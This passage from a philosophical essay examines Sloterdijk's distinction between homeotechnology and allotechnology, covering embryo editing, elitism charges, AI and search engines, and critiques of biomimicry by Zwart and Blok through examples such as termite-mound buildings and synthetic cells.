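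The imbalance is no longer hypothetical. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Like other gene editing, his method was cooperative in Sloterdijk's sense, but the twins had no say in it. Companies in the United States also sell parents estimates of how tall or intelligent their embryos might become, so that they can choose among them. The predictions are weak, but the period Sloterdijk called the "foreseeable future" has been fairly short.

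### The charge of elitism

In *Peter Sloterdijk's Technopolitics*, Della Torre (2020) accuses Sloterdijk of wanting a society divided into selectors and selected. In her reading, he turns "I can" into "I must", so that whatever technology makes possible becomes a duty, which leaves no room for ethical judgement. She concludes that his real aim is to legitimise a eugenics in which children are selected.

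Della Torre's evidence does not fully support her charge. She treats the 1999 lecture's questions about genetic reform as a programme. She also quotes Sloterdijk as writing that the feelings of "I can" and "it's a go" are at the core of modern progress, and takes this description as a recommendation. In discussing Noah's Ark, Sloterdijk says that every fantasy of an ark affirms the selection of the few as a sacred necessity, but she attributes the fantasy to him.

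In the interview with The WorldPost, however, Sloterdijk called his concept of anthropotechnics "egalitarian from the ground up", because all individuals inherit the memory of mankind and are free to surpass themselves. He criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea of a "singularity", in which human beings merge with their machines, as elitist because it could include only a tiny group. This does not fully answer the charge of elitism, since everyone may be free to surpass themselves while only some can pay for treatment at a clinic.

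The critics are more convincing when they say that Sloterdijk offers little on institutions. He told Logos that politicians need a circle of consultants, and that decisions about embryos should come out of discussion and be "embedded in checks and balances". He did not say who would appoint the consultants or who could overrule a clinic. In the same interview he said that only serious gene technicians have an "authentic cultural mandate", and that the technical community would eventually bring the cranks back into line. He was more specific about animals. He wanted a new profession of animal lawyers, and trusts to represent animals, because he thought the existing agencies could not produce an enforceable ethics.

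### Cooperation as a form of control

A deeper problem for Sloterdijk's argument is that cooperating with a process may be the most effective way to control it. A factory farm, for example, relies on the animals' own growth, appetite and fertility, and on detailed knowledge of all three. Yet Sloterdijk calls intensive livestock farming an "evil synthesis" of nomadic breeding customs and modern meat-capitalism, and he objects that the animals exist only to serve other beings. So by his own account, people can work with living processes at every stage and still dominate the animals involved.

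The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. A kind master who never uses this power still dominates. If this is right, a gentle technology may still dominate people, and to judge whether it does, one has to ask who can object and what happens when they do.

Sloterdijk could point out that cooperation makes the controller dependent too. An employer who needs skilled programmers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company that lives on its users' data needs them to stay. His forecast seems right on this point. But dependence protects only those who can withhold their cooperation. Programmers can resign and users can sometimes leave, but a pig or an embryo has no way to refuse.

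### Intelligent machines

Sloterdijk saw homeotechnology emerging with intelligent machines, although Dubouclez says that artificial intelligence is not a central topic in his philosophy. The headline of his WorldPost interview, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *The World Post interview with Peter Sloterdijk* (2015), was that man and machine will fuse into one being, but his answers were more sober. He said that artificial intelligence is a name for something long familiar, the makers' intentions that survive in tools, works and institutions.

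In *Co-Immunism In The Age Of Pandemics And Climate Change*, Gardels interviewed Sloterdijk again during the coronavirus pandemic. Sloterdijk repeated his old passage on information almost word for word, but declined to call data a new god, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari does. When Gardels asked whether human autonomy would survive artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, he answered that autonomy rests partly on technical skills, such as firing pots, melting metals and sailing ships, and that a person's strength depends on taking an active part in them. On this view, machines that take over people's skills would weaken the people who use them, which brings Sloterdijk close to Stiegler.

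Dubouclez asks what an end to domination would mean for education. Sloterdijk describes clouds as "liquidized institutions", stores of experience from which people can teach themselves, whereas schools teach by authority. Dubouclez argues that if homeotechnology fulfilled its promise, education based on authority would disappear and the learner's surroundings would replace the teacher.

He does not think this has happened. People who use a search engine do not know how it selects and ranks what they see, or for what purpose. In his view, private companies such as Google and Facebook are replacing visible public institutions such as schools, and their authority over learners is hidden. He concludes that a network without domination is still to come, and that learners need critical tools as well as access to information. Chatbots have made this problem worse, since they usually give people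 one answer instead of a list of pages to compare.

The large language models behind these chatbots fit Sloterdijk's idea of thought built into matter better than anything that existed in 2000. They fit his definition of artificial intelligence less well, because training often produces behaviour that the developers did not intend. They are also an awkward case for his ethical argument. Language models work only because of patterns in the enormous quantity of human writing they are trained on, so they depend completely on information already present in their material, as homeotechnology requires. Yet developers took much of that writing without asking the people who wrote it.

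## Later ecological uses and the test of biomimicry

"The Operable Man" is about genes and intelligent machines and mentions ecology only in passing. Sloterdijk later extended the distinction to humanity's relation with the whole Earth. Some philosophers of technology came to treat homeotechnology as another name for *biomimicry*, design that copies the forms, processes or systems of living nature. Biomimicry helps in judging the distinction because it has many products and projects, while Sloterdijk gave few examples.

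### From genes to the planet

Sloterdijk's ecological worries are older than the distinction. In *Infinite Mobilization* he compared modern people to actors who notice the stage only when their play threatens to ruin it. He connected this worry with homeotechnology in *Neither Sun nor Death*, a book of conversations with the writer Hans-Jürgen Heinrichs. *Earthing Technology* (Blok, 2017) quotes him as saying in those conversations that technology will soon be developed enough "to enable us to radically imitate nature".

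Imitating nature is different from the cooperation he had described in 2000. Gecko tape, for example, sticks to walls because its makers copied the tiny hairs on a gecko's toes. They make the hairs out of synthetic material, and no gecko takes part. Yet when Sloterdijk renamed allotechnics "heterotechnics" in his lecture on the Anthropocene, he made imitation part of the definition of homeotechnics. (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity has become one of the main forces shaping the Earth. Geologists voted in 2024 against recognising it officially, but the word is still in wide use.)

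In his writings on the Anthropocene, Sloterdijk also suggested that a homeotechnical civilisation might "multiply" the Earth. As Lemmens and Hui explain the idea, humans have added layers of technology and thought to the planet's layers of rock and life. So far people have used the new layers to exploit the older ones. If they instead used them to produce things together with the biosphere, the planet might support far more life than it does now. Lemmens and Hui call this a bold conjecture and trace it to the American designer Buckminster Fuller's *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*. Stiegler was harsher and, according to Ferreira de Barros and colleagues, thought it hubris to see "existential opportunities" in the ecological catastrophe.

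The best evidence that technology can multiply the Earth is an allotechnology, the Haber–Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War. It forces nitrogen from the air to combine with hydrogen at high temperature and very high pressure, producing ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser. Some soil bacteria make ammonia at ordinary temperatures with an enzyme. Roughly half of humanity now depends on food grown with the industrial fertiliser, but making it takes a lot of natural gas, and using it pollutes rivers and coasts. Sloterdijk could argue that this damage is why the forceful method cannot last, but he would then have to show that gentler methods can feed as many people.

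Sloterdijk became more concrete in *Die Reue des Prometheus* ("The Remorse of Prometheus", 2023), which he dedicated to the memory of the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour. In it, he calls for an "energetic pacifism", new political institutions and new technologies, including renewable energy, food made by microbes, and tiny devices that turn body movements into stored electricity. He does not call any of these homeotechnics, but Ferreira de Barros and colleagues do, and they think the examples make the concept less vague.

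Food made by microbes fits the definition of 2000, since the microbes' own metabolism does the work. A wind turbine fits less clearly, because moving air carries no information in Sloterdijk's sense and a turbine does not help the wind to become anything. The proposals are alike mainly in avoiding the burning of fossil fuels. *La Terre, vaisseau climatisé* (van Tuinen, 2007) quotes an earlier phrase of Sloterdijk's that expresses a similar idea, about moving from the rhythm of explosion to that of regeneration. Avoiding fossil fuels is a clear criterion and probably a more useful one than the original, but it concerns the source of energy, so a factory farm that runs on wind power would meet it.

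### A turn within technology

Sanne van der Hout's 2014 article "The Homeotechnological Turn" gave Sloterdijk's proposal a name and presented it as his response to the ecological crisis. Lemmens and Hui also use the term. They stress that Sloterdijk is not offering a technical fix, because he thinks culture and society must change too. He argues that human groups have so far relied on separate "immune systems" such as walls, laws and medicine, but now need a shared "co-immunity" that also protects the biosphere, on which every group depends.

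Van Tuinen reads homeotechnics through Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, a calm willingness to let things be. On this reading, Sloterdijk looks for this willingness inside technology, in the way machines lift burdens from people, for which van Tuinen (2009) uses the English word "relief" in *Air conditioning spaceship earth*. Van Tuinen also traces homeotechnics to Samuel Hahnemann, the founder of homeopathy, who tested his remedies on himself. Similarly, a homeotechnician works on material of their own kind.

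This reading depends on what van Tuinen calls "natal difference". He thinks of nature as a power to give birth to new things, and of technology as one way that power continues. The two therefore differ in degree and not in essence. To show that this does not permit everything, he cites Spinoza's joke that someone who says "I can do what I want with this table" does not mean making it eat grass.

The joke sets a very weak limit, because nobody can make a table eat grass by force either. If all technology continues nature's productivity, then strip mining does too, and preferring some technologies to others requires a further reason. Van Tuinen's reason seems to be that people who understand themselves as part of nature will have more cause to look after it. That may be true, but it would make the difference between technologies depend on people's attitudes.

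According to van Tuinen, the exemplary model for Sloterdijk's approach is the spaceship, where nobody can take the air for granted. It is an odd model for cooperation with nature, since everything aboard has to be put there, but it does illustrate the difficulty. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona with its own soils, plants and miniature ocean. Over the next sixteen months the oxygen in the air fell from about 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump in more. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, while the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen. The designers had relied on living processes throughout without understanding them well enough.

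### Why philosophers equate homeotechnology with biomimicry

Zwart, in *What is mimicked by biomimicry?*, lists homeotechnology among the other names for biomimicry. Blok (2016) explains why in *Biomimicry and the Materiality of Ecological Technology and Innovation*. Sloterdijk based homeotechnology on the imitation of nature and expected it to replace domination with learning. Janine Benyus, the American writer who popularized the word "biomimicry" with her 1997 book of that title, promised much the same. Her examples were leaves, shells and other products of evolution that, she wrote, do what we want to do without burning fossil fuels or polluting the planet.

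Equating homeotechnology with biomimicry fits Sloterdijk's later definition better than his first, since gecko tape copies a living thing without using one, while insulin production uses living things without copying them. Some technologies do both, but a success for biomimicry is not necessarily a success for the idea in "The Operable Man".

Zwart finds three paradoxes in biomimicry. It is supposed to be new, yet people have copied nature for as long as they have made things. It makes technology more natural, but only by first making nature look technological. Its supporters call it friendly to nature, though it may give people more thorough control over living things than they have ever had.

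Zwart answers the first paradox with a three-stage history modelled on Hegel's dialectic. In the first stage, craftsmen had to respect their materials. In Aristotle's examples, the carpenter knew wood and the physician assisted the body's own tendency to recover. In the second stage, which Zwart identifies with allotechnology, people found that natural tendencies often conflict with human wishes and began to use technology against nature. The resulting damage now drives a third stage, homeotechnology, in which people try to make peace with nature using the knowledge they gained while fighting it.

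He argues that people copy something new in the third stage. Cathedral builders could imitate the look of a sacred grove in stone, while molecular biologists imitate the programme by which a living thing works. An artificial leaf may well therefore be a flat blue rectangle.

Zwart's history is more plausible than Sloterdijk's because it has a place for the craftsman, whereas Sloterdijk counted nearly all technology before the present as allotechnology. The third stage is its weak point. People may well want to reconcile technology with nature, but fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so the second stage is hardly over. Buildings modelled on termite mounds also show that copying a process instead of a shape does not require molecular biology.

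### Two ways to make a cell

Zwart uses synthetic cells to discuss the other two paradoxes. His main case is BaSyC ("Building a Synthetic Cell"), a project that five Dutch universities and a research institute began in September 2017 with 18.8 million euros of public money. The researchers want to build a cell from lifeless molecules that can maintain and reproduce itself. Zwart took part as the project's "embedded" philosopher. No such cell existed when he wrote, and he thought the team might achieve only a partial reconstruction.

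He contrasts this with the work of Craig Venter's group. In 2010 they built a copy of a bacterium's genome, about a million base pairs long, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. They wanted a cell "controlled only by the synthetic chromosome". Zwart sees a will to control in that phrase. For him, building a cell from the bottom up is the prime example of biomimicry, because the researchers have to recreate the whole that earlier biologists took apart.

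If cooperation is the test, however, the ranking is nearly reversed, because Venter's group has the more cooperative method despite its more domineering language. The group needed a living cell with working membranes, enzymes and ribosomes, because a chromosome by itself does nothing. They also had to meet that cell's requirements exactly, and a single missing base in one essential gene delayed them for weeks. When they later reduced the genome to 473 genes, they did not know what 149 of them did. "Controlled" is therefore rather too strong a word. The Dutch team can rely on molecules that assemble themselves, such as the lipids that form membranes in water, but it has no living partner.

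Zwart also has reservations about BaSyC. Its cells might clean up pollution or make medicines, but they would also be tools that people could reprogramme at will and produce on an assembly line. Researchers must use laboratory instruments to reveal a cell's molecules before they can copy them, and they come to see nature itself as an enormous laboratory. He thinks such a project probably makes technology more natural and nature more artificial.

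Zwart concludes that biomimicry also needs an ethos of respect for nature, and illustrates this with Ian McEwan's novel *Solar*. In the novel, the physicist Michael Beard builds a power plant using a dead colleague's notes on artificial photosynthesis, and the project collapses because he stole them. The plot proves little, since McEwan chose the outcome and a real plant built on stolen notes could produce clean energy. But Sloterdijk expected advanced technology to make people more cooperative, and if biomimicry requires a cooperative attitude from the start, as Zwart's conclusion suggests, it cannot be relied on to produce one.

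### What the copy of a termite mound copies

Blok's objection goes further than Zwart's paradoxes. It is easiest to follow through one of Blok's examples, the termite mound. Architects have copied the mound's ventilation to cool large buildings.

Biomimicry's claim to be better than ordinary engineering rests on the idea that its designers learn from nature. Before architects can copy a termite mound, however, they have to describe it, and they describe it as an air-conditioning system. Blok finds this kind of description throughout the field. The materials scientist Julian Vincent, for instance, speaks of "four billion years' worth of R&D" in the natural world. Blok does not think these are just figures of speech, since some of the same people say openly that they want to close the gap between nature and technology. They therefore imitate nature as engineers already see it. If a termite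 mound is one more piece of technology, copying it is a transfer from one technology to another, and the act of copying does not distinguish learning from nature from exploiting it.

The history of the best-known building of this type supports him. The Eastgate Centre, an office and shopping complex in Harare, opened in 1996. At night, fans draw cool air through the building's heavy concrete structure, which then absorbs heat during the day. Its architect, Mick Pearce, took the idea from termite mounds, which people believed kept the nest at a steady temperature by circulating air. In 2008 the biologist Scott Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar pointed out that the nest's temperature instead follows that of the soil around it, and that the mound works more like a lung, exchanging gases with the help of the wind. The building still saves energy because its design was good engineering, even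 though it was based on a mistaken idea of how termite mounds work.

Blok's argument is weakest where it assumes that describing something in technical terms commits people to exploiting it. A cardiologist can call the heart a pump and still respect the patient. But Blok's conclusion does not need that step. Imitation is a relation between two designs, so it does not determine how people treat living things and places. For example, the same cooling system would work just as well in the head office of a logging company.

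Biomimicry's defenders can respond with either a strong or a weak concept of it. On the strong concept, which is close to Benyus's, nature is a standard as well as a model, and a design is ecologically right insofar as it follows nature's principles. This would separate learning from exploitation. But people would have to know those principles, which the termite case shows they may not, and copy them without adding anything of their own. The strong concept also treats whatever has survived evolution as good, including a wasp whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

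In the weak concept of biomimicry, nature only provides inspiration. The chemist Joanna Aizenberg, for example, wants to rework natural materials and strategies into devices that outperform anything we have today. The weak concept accurately describes much successful research, and designers can follow it without claiming to know what nature really is. But it provides no ethical standard, since a designer can take inspiration from an organism and still destroy its habitat.

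Sloterdijk needs the strong concept of biomimicry for his ethics, because following nature counts in a technology's favour only under that concept. His examples and his talk of "artificial settings" fit the weak concept. He could combine the two by taking ideas from nature and judging the resulting technologies by their effects on the biosphere. That would be sensible, but the ethical judgement would then depend entirely on those effects.

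### Blok's remedy

Blok criticises Sloterdijk for staying too close to human interests. In Blok's reading, Sloterdijk believes human intelligence can guarantee a sustainable future by directing the integration of technology with the biosphere. This leaves humans managing the planet, and Blok thinks the same wish to manage nature helped cause the crisis.

Blok's alternative starts from Spinoza's *conatus*, the striving of each thing to persist in its own being. The environmental philosopher Freya Mathews had already applied this idea to biomimicry, adding a principle that organisms pursue their own existence while avoiding conflict with others where they can. Blok rejects this principle because organisms also destroy each other and remake their surroundings. He keeps the idea of striving, extends it from living things to all matter, and argues that things become what they are by responding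 to one another. For example, predators become hunters and prey become hiders in response to each other. He calls this "responsive conativity".

A technology that imitated nature in this sense would have to meet five conditions:

1. It organises itself to some degree.
2. It regulates and repairs itself, and adapts to changes.
3. Its makers accept that part of nature will always escape their understanding, so that the technology can fail.
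4. It develops in response to the other things around it.
5. It responds to the wider ecosystem on which it depends.

Blok is frank about the price, which is that people give up full control over what they make.

These conditions would make homeotechnology mean more than good intentions, but they do not pick out the right technologies. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads organise themselves, adapt, respond to everything around them and are far beyond human control. They have also poisoned large numbers of the native animals that try to eat them. Blok could say that the toads violate the fifth condition, but then "responsive" would have to mean something like "good for the ecosystem", and his own account of responsiveness includes destruction. In a footnote to the 2016 paper he even leaves open how far the engineers'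 version of biomimicry might be responsive too.

Giving up control is also a strange requirement to impose in every case. Geneticists sometimes build a "kill switch" into engineered bacteria so that the bacteria die if they escape. By Blok's standard this makes the bacteria less like nature, though it may be the most considerate thing their makers can do for the surrounding ecosystem.

Blok's best example is the "living machine" of the ecological designers Nancy and John Todd, who clean sewage by passing it through tanks of bacteria, plants, snails and fish. The organisms feed on the waste as they would in a pond, and nobody has to direct each step. The living machine has as strong a claim as any technology to be called homeotechnology, under both Sloterdijk's first definition and his later one. But the operators still decide what goes in and judge the system by testing the water that comes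 out.
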